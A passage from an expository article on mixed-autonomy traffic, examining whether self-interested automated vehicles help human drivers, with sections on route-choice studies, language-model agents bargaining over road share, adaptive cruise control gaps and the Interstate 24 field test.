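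AVs cannot raise the total if every trip passes through the same points in the same order, with a choice of parallel roads between consecutive points. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) proves a similar guarantee for a broader class of networks. The guarantee requires that all drivers have access to all routes and that no part of the network behaves as in Braess's paradox, where an extra road slows everyone down because selfish drivers crowd onto it.

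Where such a shortcut exists, altruistic AVs can increase total travel time. In one of Yi and Wei's examples, travellers can cross a small grid of streets with a shortcut in the middle or take a long direct road. The published parameters imply that with human drivers only, every trip takes 13.9 units of time, while the empty direct road takes 18.3. An AV that takes the direct road loses 4.4 units but expects to save the other travellers 4.9. Human drivers respond to the freed space by using the shortcut more, which wastes part of the saving. The other travellers therefore gain slightly less than the AV loses, and total travel time rises.

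By the same calculation, total travel time in this example peaks only about 0.1 per cent above its original level, at an AV share of roughly 5 per cent. Yi and Wei found that, with different travel times on the direct road, the total fell overall as the AV share grew. They also prove that, under common assumptions about congestion, a central controller of the AVs would reach the same equilibrium as AVs that choose separately. The controller in their model takes the human drivers' routes as given, but one that anticipated how those drivers would respond could keep its cars off the direct road.

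### Why lanes and routes may differ

The results may differ because sorting vehicles into lanes can free road space, whereas route choice mostly determines who gets the existing space. None of the studies tests this interpretation. The cooperation surplus in the bargaining model depends on type sensitivity, but in the route simulations all vehicles keep the same gaps, so putting AVs and human drivers on separate roads would save no space.

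If AVs only redistributed delay, the human drivers' losses would cancel out the AVs' gains, as they did with the simple rule in Saint-Arnoult. Selfish learning mostly redistributed delay in Ingolstadt, where the human drivers' losses offset about two thirds of the AVs' gain, assuming that both groups make equally long trips. In Csömör, the losses offset about one third. The rest of the gain is a real improvement, probably because the AVs found better routes than the people they replaced.

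Shorter gaps between vehicles might not be enough to protect human drivers in a road network. In *Incentivizing Efficient Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2021) model parallel roads where AVs raise capacity by keeping shorter gaps. They note that replacing human-driven cars with AVs can still increase average travel time if everyone chooses routes selfishly.

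The human drivers in the two kinds of simulation also respond differently. On the ring road, they follow a fixed rule that responds to the surrounding traffic, so they can move into gaps that AVs leave. In Ingolstadt and Provins, they keep choosing routes by habit however crowded those routes become. To test both differences on the same network, a simulation could give the AVs in Ingolstadt the type-sensitive headways from the ring road and let the human drivers keep learning.

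## Language models bargaining over road space

In the road-share game, each class submits a single bid, and on the ring road the AVs only change lanes, so neither model includes negotiation. In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues replaced the equations with two language models that negotiate over the width of the road, one for all the AVs and one for all the HVs. The language models agreed far more often when instructed to be fair, but fair agents also left more of the road unclaimed. The talks simulate how a whole class might argue for its share of the road, and nobody proposes that cars hold them in traffic.

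### The rules of the talks

Both agents know the densities of the two classes, scaled so that they add up to at most 1. A random draw decides which agent goes first, and the order stays the same throughout. In each round, an agent writes a private bid, which is the road share it is aiming for, and a public bid, which is the share it claims. It adds a private note to the private bid and a message to the public bid. The opponent sees only the public bid and the message.

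If the public bids add up to 1 or less at the end of a round, the talks end and each class gets the share it claimed. Any unclaimed road stays unused. If the two classes have not agreed after five rounds, they divide the whole road in proportion to their densities.

Delay reduces the value of a share. With a discount factor of 0.9, a share p settled in round t is worth:

U = p · 0.9^(t − 1)

A share agreed in round 3 is therefore worth 81 per cent of its full value. A share agreed in round 5 or set by the density-proportional fallback is worth about 66 per cent.

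The table shows a negotiation from the study's appendix. The AVs have a density of 0.6 and the HVs 0.3, both agents have instructions to be fair, and the HV agent bids first.

| Round | HV private bid | HV public bid | AV private bid | AV public bid | Public total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

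After discounting, the deal is worth 0.527 to the AVs and 0.284 to the HVs, compared with 0.437 and 0.219 under the fallback. However, the AV agent could have ended the talks in round 1 by claiming the 0.60 that the HV agent had left. That deal would have been worth 0.60 to the AVs and 0.40 to the HVs, so two more rounds of bargaining made both classes worse off.

The private notes suggest that the model did not fully understand the rules. In round 1, the HV agent wrote that it had chosen its private bid "to signal my willingness to compromise", although its opponent could not see private bids.

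### How often the agents agreed

Zhou and colleagues varied each density from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, which gives 45 pairs that add up to at most 1. They combined these with four pairings of aims. An aggressive agent had to get as much of the road as possible for its own class, and a fair one had to find a division that was fair to both. In half the trials, the agents also received a paragraph of traffic knowledge explaining that speed falls as density rises and that human drivers need longer gaps than AVs. Three repeats of each combination gave 1,080 trials. Both agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google.

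A companion paper from October, *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), uses the same design and gives matching agreement rates.

| Aims | Agreement with traffic knowledge | Mean rounds with knowledge | Agreement without knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.85% | 3.77 | 29.63% |
| Only the HV agent fair | 54.81% | 2.82 | 70.37% |
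| Only the AV agent fair | 83.70% | 1.77 | 85.93% |
| Both fair | 99.26% | 1.10 | 100% |

Collective rationality is about self-interested classes, so only the first row is directly relevant to it. The other rows resemble the studies of altruistic AVs because they change at least one side's objective.

Agreement was rarest when the two classes had equal densities. With traffic knowledge, two aggressive agents agreed in one of 15 equal-density trials (6.67 per cent), compared with 42 of 120 trials with unequal densities. If equal densities made no difference, so few agreements would occur about 2 per cent of the time. This calculation treats the trials as independent, but the 15 equal-density trials cover only five density pairs. The gap is smaller over all aims, with and without knowledge. Zhou and colleagues report agreement in 57.5 per cent of trials with equal densities, 73.3 per cent when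 HVs were denser and 68.5 per cent when AVs were.

Negotiations ended in agreement more often when the AV agent was fair than when the HV agent was. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the traffic knowledge, without which the gap in agreement rates narrowed from 28.9 to 15.6 percentage points. HV agents with this knowledge cited safety buffers and slow human reactions to justify larger claims, even when they aimed to be fair. Such claims can be reasonable, since the HVs in the worked example with equal numbers of both classes needed 55.4 per cent of the road just to keep their mixed-state speed.

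Differences in wording may explain some of the remaining gap. When only the HV agent was fair, the AV agent's instructions were to get as much road as possible "even if this harms" the HVs. When only the AV agent was fair, the HV agent's instructions mentioned reducing the AVs' road share but not harming them. The harsher wording could make either agent bargain harder. Swapping the two sets of instructions would show how much the role itself matters.

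### Agreement and unclaimed road

Zhou and colleagues count an outcome as Pareto-efficient if the agents agree and together claim more than 80 per cent of the road. When both agents were fair and had traffic knowledge, 99.26 per cent of trials ended in agreement, but only 72.59 per cent met this standard. In 36 of the 134 agreements, at least a fifth of the road was unclaimed. Two aggressive agents wasted much less road when they agreed, claiming 96 per cent of it on average, and 42 of their 43 agreements met the standard.

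Zhou and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between coordination and utilisation, but the trade-off applies only to talks that succeed. Across all 135 trials in each condition, aggressive agents met the standard 31 per cent of the time, less than half as often as fair agents.

The rules of the talks probably cause much of the waste. Aggressive agents start with claims that are too high and lower them until they agree, so their final claims tend to add up to just under 1. Fair agents usually agree in the first round, which ends the talks before anyone can claim the remaining road. If the first agent claims 0.35 and the second 0.40, a quarter of the road goes unused, although the second agent could have taken it without any loss to the first. If the rules divided unclaimed road between the two classes, fair agents could agree just as often and waste nothing.

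Language models also reach inefficient deals in other negotiations. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), who did not create the road-share game, had models negotiate over five issues at once. The models agreed in 96.2 per cent of cases, but only 0.7 per cent of the deals were Pareto-efficient. Newer models have the same weakness. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a study of buyer-seller negotiations, the best model reached the efficient frontier in 21.2 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 14.5 per cent. The traffic talks were easier than the negotiations in *Mind or Message?*, where the models had to work out each other's hidden priorities. In the traffic talks, the second agent only had to subtract the first agent's bid from 1.

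### What happens when talks fail

The appendix also contains a failed negotiation between two aggressive agents. The AVs have a density of 0.7 and the HVs 0.2, and the AV agent bids first. The last column, calculated from the study's rules, shows the discounted value the HVs would have received by claiming only what the AV agent had left unclaimed.

| Round | AV public bid | HV public bid | Value to HVs of taking the rest |
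|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.203 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.230 |

The AV agent lowered its claim by 0.05 each time and the HV agent raised its own by the same amount, so the total stayed at 1.15. Waiting was worthwhile for the HV agent because the share left for it kept growing faster than the discount reduced its value. But in the last round it passed up a deal worth 0.230 and received the fallback, worth 0.146. It had written in its private note that a bid of 0.50 "ensures we avoid the worst possible fallback outcome", but that bid triggered the fallback. The AV agent also made a mistake by asking for 0.65 in the last round, although the fallback guaranteed it 0.778.

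Self-interested players who understood these rules would never end in deadlock. We can show this by reasoning backwards from round 5, where the second player accepts anything at least as good as its fallback share f. In round 4 it accepts 0.9f, because waiting would reduce the value by a tenth. By the same reasoning, it accepts 0.9⁴f, or about 0.656f, in round 1. The first player therefore opens by claiming 1 − 0.656f, the second accepts the rest, and every negotiation ends at once with the whole road in use. In the failed negotiation, this opening claim would have been 0.854, and the AV agent opened with 0.85.

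Zhou and colleagues do not make this comparison, so the 31.85 per cent agreement rate shows how a small language model behaves when told to be aggressive, not what self-interest would lead to under these rules. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) did compare language models with a theoretical equilibrium, in negotiations between supply-chain buyers and sellers. The models agreed in 98.9 per cent of cases but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium.

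The messages give some idea of how talks broke down. In all 330 failed negotiations, at least one agent raised its claim right after the other had criticised its position or pressed it to give way. This happened in only 20 of the 750 successful ones. Agents answered pressure with more pressure about equally often in successful and failed talks (43 and 42 per cent of the time), but they lowered their claims after such pressure 52 per cent of the time in successful talks and only 24 per cent in failed ones. Failed talks always last five rounds, which gives more chances for a clash, so Zhou and colleagues treat the pattern as an association, not a cause.

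The talks also differ from the original game in that failure divides the entire road between the two classes instead of leaving them mixed. In round 5, one class can therefore gain only what the other loses, so there is no surplus from cooperation. The discount gives the agents a reason to settle early, but refusing does not reduce the total road space the two classes receive. At equal densities, two fair agents that settle for 0.40 each get less road than two that fail to agree and get 0.50 each. Since failed talks also separate the classes, the agreement rate does not measure how often traffic would reach the separated state.

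### Road shares without speeds

The agents bargain for road space, and their payoffs do not include speed. In the original game, a division is efficient only if it uses the whole road, so the study's threshold of 80 per cent is much looser. In the worked example, the two classes together need 96.3 per cent of the road to travel as fast as they do when mixed. A deal that used 81 per cent would count as Pareto-efficient in the study, but at least one class would be slower than if the two had stayed mixed.

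A deal that uses the whole road can still leave human drivers worse off. In the same example, an equal split would slow the HVs as much as the reserved lane on a two-lane road did.

Among aggressive agents with traffic knowledge, the AVs' negotiated share of the road rose almost in step with their share of the vehicles (a rank correlation of 0.935). But AVs in the minority received 4.6 percentage points more road than their share of the vehicles, and AVs in the majority received 9.1 points less, so the bargaining pulled the division towards an even split. With the headways of the worked example, AVs need less road than their share of the vehicles in both cases for the two classes to drive equally fast, so minority AVs received road that human drivers needed more.

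Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers coordination and the allocation of road space but does not directly establish Nash equilibria or theoretical Pareto efficiency. A test for collective rationality would have to give the agents payoffs based on speed and leave the classes mixed when talks fail.

### One small model and its instructions

Zhou and colleagues also caution that they used a single language model with few repeats, so other models or prompts might produce different patterns. In the companion paper, they add that the realism of the talks still needs to be validated empirically. No one has compared the bids with the behaviour of human drivers or real AVs.

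A larger model might avoid some of the errors in the two negotiations above. Liang and Xu compared three sizes of one model family. The smallest, with 14 billion parameters, and the largest both reached a deal every time, but 5.4 per cent of the smallest model's deals lost money for one side, compared with none of the largest model's. The AV agent made a similar error in the failed negotiation, where its last bid was below its guaranteed share.

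The effect of the agents' aims may come from how language models follow instructions rather than from anything particular to traffic. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all based on GPT-4o-mini. In about 120,000 negotiations over matters such as furniture prices, rent and job offers, agents with warm instructions reached deals more often but gained less from each deal, while dominant agents gained more. The fair and aggressive agents in the traffic talks differed in much the same way.

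## Road tests and the measured behaviour of automated vehicles

The cooperation surplus depends on headways that Chen and colleagues had to assume. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) allows a partial check of those assumptions because it is widely available and regulates the gap to the vehicle ahead, although a human driver still steers and picks the lane.

### The gaps that cruise control keeps

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes ACC as switching between two modes. It holds the driver's chosen speed on a clear road and, behind another vehicle, holds the driver's chosen gap without exceeding that speed. The 2023 Nissan Rogue has three gap settings, of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds.

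| Follower and leader | Assumed in the ring-road simulation (s) | Nissan Rogue with ACC (s) |
|---|---|---|
| AV behind HV | 1.25 | 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 |
| AV behind AV | 1.0 | 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 |

The assumed 1.25 seconds behind a human driver is close to the car's shortest setting, and the assumed 1 second behind another AV is shorter than that setting. More importantly, the gap depends on the setting and not on the type of vehicle in front, so ACC of this kind has no type sensitivity. If human drivers don't distinguish between types of leader either, the surplus is zero.

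In the worked example, replacing the AVs with these cars gives a mixed speed of 16.6 metres per second at the shortest setting, 14.9 at the middle one and 12.8 at the longest. With human drivers only, traffic would move at 14.9, so cars on the longest setting slow everyone down. Separating the classes would not let both go faster in any of these cases.

The time gap that human drivers keep is also uncertain. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) used values chosen to reproduce realistic stop-and-go waves, and gave their simulated human drivers a time gap of 1.24 seconds, compared with the 1.5 seconds that Chen and colleagues used. If 1.24 seconds is more accurate, even the shortest ACC setting saves hardly any road space.

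Robotaxis need separate measurements, because their software does much more than hold a gap. Simulations by Lyu and colleagues, calibrated on recorded AVs, provide a little indirect evidence. Grouping AVs increased the simulated flow, which suggests that at least one class of vehicle is sensitive to the type of vehicle ahead, but does not show which class. A direct test would record the same AV following an AV and a human-driven vehicle at the same speed.

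### Whether type sensitivity needs communication

A follower can vary its gap without a radio link if it can recognise what is ahead. The truck drivers on Interstate 80 apparently did so by eye. A very short gap is harder to justify without communication, because an AV that receives a warning before its leader brakes can safely follow more closely than one that must detect the braking itself. Lee and colleagues mention a 1997 demonstration on Interstate 15 in San Diego, in which communication between vehicles made high-speed platoons possible.

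Carmakers have not followed that example in the cars they sell. *Reduce Emissions and Improve Traffic Flow Through Collaborative Autonomy* (Patire, Dion and Bayen, 2024) reports that most if not all driver-assistance functions use only the car's own sensors, and that carmakers have no incentive to share detailed data in real time. The 1-second headway therefore describes a possible future fleet better than it describes the cars of 2024.

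An ordinary car could become type-sensitive with modest changes. A computer could select the 1.2-second setting behind another AV and the 1.5-second setting behind a human driver. In the worked example, this would create a surplus of 4 per cent, slightly more than the assumed headways do. The computer would only need data on which nearby cars were automated, which a central server that tracks the fleet could supply.

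### Disturbances that grow along a line of cars

The calculation of the surplus also assumes steady traffic. A line of vehicles is string-stable if a small change in speed at the front fades as it passes backwards. If each car instead slows by 10 per cent more than the one ahead, a dip of 1 metre per second grows to 2.6 metres per second after ten cars, and in a long enough line some cars come to a stop.

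Patire and colleagues report that the ACC systems commonly sold today are not string-stable, citing a 2020 analysis of field data by Gunter and colleagues. They expect that more such cars may make traffic worse, especially for people whose own cars lack the technology. (Bayen helps to lead a project that develops an alternative, so the report has a case to make.)

This is a problem for collective rationality because automated cars drive directly behind one another in the separated state, and such blocks amplified disturbances in the simulations by Lyu and colleagues. The bargaining model cannot represent this amplification because each class in it drives at a constant speed for a given density.

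### From a circular track to a simulated one

The first field tests of AVs in mixed traffic studied stop-and-go waves. In 2016, a team including Benedetto Piccoli and Daniel Work repeated an earlier Japanese experiment in which cars driven around a circle developed a traffic jam with no outside cause, then showed that an automated car could reduce it. Patire and colleagues describe trials of this kind with more than 20 vehicles, in which controlling the speed of one vehicle dampened the waves. One study of the trials estimated that reducing or eliminating the waves may cut carbon dioxide emissions by 15 per cent and nitrogen oxides by 73 per cent.

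Those figures are hard to transfer to a highway. On a closed circle, every driver is directly or indirectly following the automated car, so its steady speed affects all of them, and no new vehicles arrive to start another wave. The automated car's task was to leave a safe gap and be easy to follow, not to compete for road space.

*Emergent Behaviors in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) then applied deep reinforcement learning to simulated mixed traffic, including a ring road. The simulated AVs learned to stabilise traffic and form platoons, behaviours that engineers had previously designed by hand. The Berkeley group behind this work also built Flow, software that connects traffic simulators to learning algorithms, and used it to train a controller that reproduced the result of the 2016 trial. The group then extended the approach to freeways and city streets.

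### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022 the two groups tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, as part of a consortium called CIRCLES. For five days they drove up to 100 cars in the morning rush hour, on a highway where 276 cameras recorded every vehicle along 4.2 miles. Lee and colleagues report that 97 of the cars used a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

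The controller only changed the speed and gap settings of the car's own ACC, by imitating presses of the buttons on the steering wheel. A server sent each car a target speed based on traffic farther ahead. Hired drivers steered and kept to assigned routes and lanes.

The controller's reward at each moment was:

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_target)² − c₃E − c₄I

Here a is the car's acceleration, v is its speed, and v_target is the speed suggested by the server. E is the average fuel consumption of the car and the human-driven vehicles behind it, and I is 1 if the gap ahead is too short or too long. The weights c₁ to c₄ are constants. The objective is joint because E includes the fuel used by other drivers.

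Jang and colleagues gave earlier versions of the controller a more selfish reward. The first counted only the AV's own fuel. In simulation, most of the controllers trained this way made fuel economy worse, and those that saved fuel for the AV did not save any for traffic as a whole. The next version also counted the fuel of 24 human-driven vehicles behind the AV. Fuel economy then improved by 20 per cent for all the vehicles and by 27 per cent for the AV.

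The new reward may not explain all of the improvement, because Jang and colleagues also made the controller plan further ahead and let it observe the leader's past speeds. The comparison also concerns fuel, not speed, and vehicles in the training simulation could not sort themselves into lanes. Even so, learning from a self-interested reward brought human drivers no benefit in this case.

### What the cameras recorded

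In a simulation based on recorded Interstate 24 traffic, the final controller improved overall fuel economy by 9.1 per cent at an AV share of 4 per cent. The road test produced no comparable figure, because nobody could know how traffic would have moved that morning without the AVs. Jang and colleagues instead compared vehicles close behind an active AV with vehicles farther back.

Close behind an AV, speeds varied less and vehicles used less fuel on average. If the spread of speeds and accelerations is drawn as an ellipse, the figures for slow traffic on the Friday imply that the ellipse was about 16 per cent smaller in the first 300 metres behind an AV than in the next 300.

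Traffic was also slower close behind the AVs. Jang and colleagues explain that the AVs drive more slowly to open up gaps that absorb waves. This complicates the fuel result, because the team measured consumption at each instant, and a slower car usually burns less fuel per second even if it burns just as much per mile. For drivers who care mainly about speed, the measurements show no gain.

Comparisons between days are weaker still. The consortium treated Tuesday as the baseline without AVs, but the weather was bad that day, and the published schedule lists eight cars testing the controller. The fleet's controllers were on 38 per cent of the time on Wednesday and 78 per cent on Thursday. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase partly to more reliable traffic information, but Jang and colleagues report that the server responded slowly or not at all on Thursday.

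Drivers could also decide when to switch the controller on. If they did so more readily in calm traffic, the traffic behind active AVs would look calm even if the controller had no effect. Lee and colleagues describe one wave that shrank as two active AVs passed through it, grew as four inactive ones did, and shrank again when more active ones arrived. A working controller should produce this pattern, but this is only one wave, picked from several mornings of traffic. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

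### Why smoothing traffic is a different test

The Interstate 24 cars could not have shown collective rationality, even with perfect measurements, because their reward included other vehicles' fuel use, a server coordinated their speeds, and people chose the cars' lanes in advance. A self-interested AV in the ring-road simulation has no such reward or coordination, and it learns only when to change lanes.

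The two approaches also have opposite effects on headways. A car that smooths traffic leaves extra room so it can roll through a wave without braking, while AVs in the bargaining game free up road by following one another more closely.

There were also too few AVs for sorting to matter, as they account for about 1 per cent of the recorded data points. At that share, with the headways of the worked example, the surplus would be about 0.13 per cent of the road, and no camera system could detect the resulting change in speed.

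Patire and colleagues say the technology was not specifically intended to increase flow or shorten journeys. They also expect drivers may need an incentive to use it, such as lower tolls. Altruistic AVs at the weaving ramp have the same difficulty, which self-interested vehicles are supposed to avoid.

### A controller that looks for an equilibrium

A more recent field test comes closer to the theory, because its controller tries to satisfy each vehicle as well as the group. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic*, treat an intersection as a potential game. In such a game, one score for the whole group rises whenever a vehicle changes its action to its own advantage, and falls whenever the change is to its disadvantage:

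uᵢ(new action) > uᵢ(old action) exactly when S(new action) > S(old action)

Here uᵢ is the utility of vehicle i, S is the group's score, and all other vehicles keep the same actions. If S is at its maximum, no vehicle can gain by changing its action alone, so the joint optimum is also a Nash equilibrium.

This condition does not by itself select a good equilibrium, because the result depends heavily on how the designer constructs the score. In the invented table of speeds near the beginning, S could be 2 when both classes keep to their own parts, 1 when both roam and 0 otherwise. Swapping the 2 and the 1 would satisfy the condition equally well, but S would then be highest when both classes roam, which makes both slower.

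Fang and colleagues build theirs from each vehicle's progress, comfort and safety. They weight each vehicle by how much it contributes to the group's result, and update their estimate of a human driver's preferences when the driver does something unexpected. At simulated intersections, between 93 and 99 per cent of runs ended without a collision or a long delay, depending on the share of AVs.

The field test combined two or three real AVs with virtual human-driven vehicles, for a total of five to twelve vehicles per scene. Safety drivers sat in the real cars. The paper shows two runs in detail:

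- In the first, a start-up's commercial software controlled two AVs that met one human driver. All three accelerated for 8 seconds, braked abruptly and came to a deadlock. The human driver then went first. Both AVs remained stationary until their safety drivers took over, at about 24 and 35 seconds.
- In the second, the new controller handled a busier scene with three additional virtual vehicles. One of these refused to slow down, so the controller made an AV give way, and the vehicles cleared the intersection.

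The runs are not a fair comparison of the two controllers. In the second run, the human driver's vehicle had a communication unit that displayed recommended actions, and the driver considered accelerating but then followed the advice. The better result may therefore have come from informing the driver. It could also be due to chance, since each controller was run only once, and the paper does not estimate how often either would succeed.

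The AVs also relied on the controller to reach their equilibrium. It computed a joint plan from shared positions and speeds, which Fang and colleagues assume are accurate. Their result concerns how to coordinate vehicles whose interests differ, whereas the claim about collective rationality is that such vehicles need no coordinator.

### How people drive around automated cars

Human drivers could undo a separated state or help to create one, depending on how they treat AVs. Chung and colleagues cite evidence that people follow AVs more closely than they follow other cars, and this behaviour would shrink the surplus. Whether people also enter the AVs' lanes or squeeze into their gaps matters just as much, because the simulated human drivers changed lanes by a fixed rule.

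Large gaps make it easy for other drivers to cut in. At 30 miles per hour, a 2-second gap is about 27 metres long. If another car moves into it and follows 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead, the car with ACC ends up about 2 seconds later than before once it restores its own gap. One loss is trivial, but there could be many on a long commute in dense traffic, so a self-interested AV would have a reason to shorten its gaps.

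For the Interstate 24 test, Lee and colleagues added software to the cars whose acceleration they controlled directly, so that the cars would detect a vehicle cutting in and avoid braking harder than necessary. In one example, a car cut in 65 metres ahead, the main controller commanded sharp braking, and the added software smoothed the response for 2.9 seconds. The example shows how an AV can turn a harmless lane change into a disturbance for everyone behind it by braking too hard, but it is not evidence that people cut in front of AVs more often than in front of other cars.

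The Interstate 24 fleet consisted of production models with added electronics, so other motorists probably responded to the gaps and speeds they saw, not to the idea of a driverless car. A marked robotaxi might make drivers more cautious, or more opportunistic if they expect it to yield. In the first intersection run, the human driver left the deadlock while two AVs waited, but one driver in one deadlock is not enough to show that drivers usually do this.

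Researchers could answer part of the question with the highway recordings, which cover the traffic around each fleet car. The consortium knows when each controller was active, so they could compare how often vehicles cut in front of the same car with its controller on and off, at similar speeds and gap lengths. If the rates matched, gap size alone would probably explain the behaviour. The recorded trajectories last only 18 seconds on average, which is long enough to count lane changes but too short to follow a driver who gradually settles into one lane.

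### What a road test of self-interest would require

Neither these field tests nor the studies by Li, Chen, Zhang and their co-authors let self-interested AVs choose their own lanes among human drivers and then check whether both classes gain. None of this work therefore tests on the road the claim that self-interest is enough.

A test on an open highway would need a large fleet. At 55 vehicles per mile of lane, four lanes of the Interstate 24 test section hold about 920 vehicles. An AV share of 25 per cent, the lowest in the ring-road simulation, would require about 230 AVs on the section at once. The consortium had 100 cars, and at any moment many were on the return trip or elsewhere on their routes. As a next step, it proposed a six-month pilot in California with more than 1,000 vehicles, which could reach that share only if the cars were concentrated on one bridge or managed lane.

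A closed track would be more practical. A three-lane ring 1 kilometre long, at the density of the worked example, holds 102 vehicles, about as many as the consortium put on the road. Half of them could use ACC that switches between the 1.2-second and 1.5-second settings according to the vehicle ahead, with software that picks the faster lane. If the classes separated completely and shared the gain evenly, both would drive between 5 and 6 per cent faster than in mixed traffic. Repeated runs, with and without the lane-choice software, could show whether that happens when the other 51 vehicles have human drivers who choose their own lanes.
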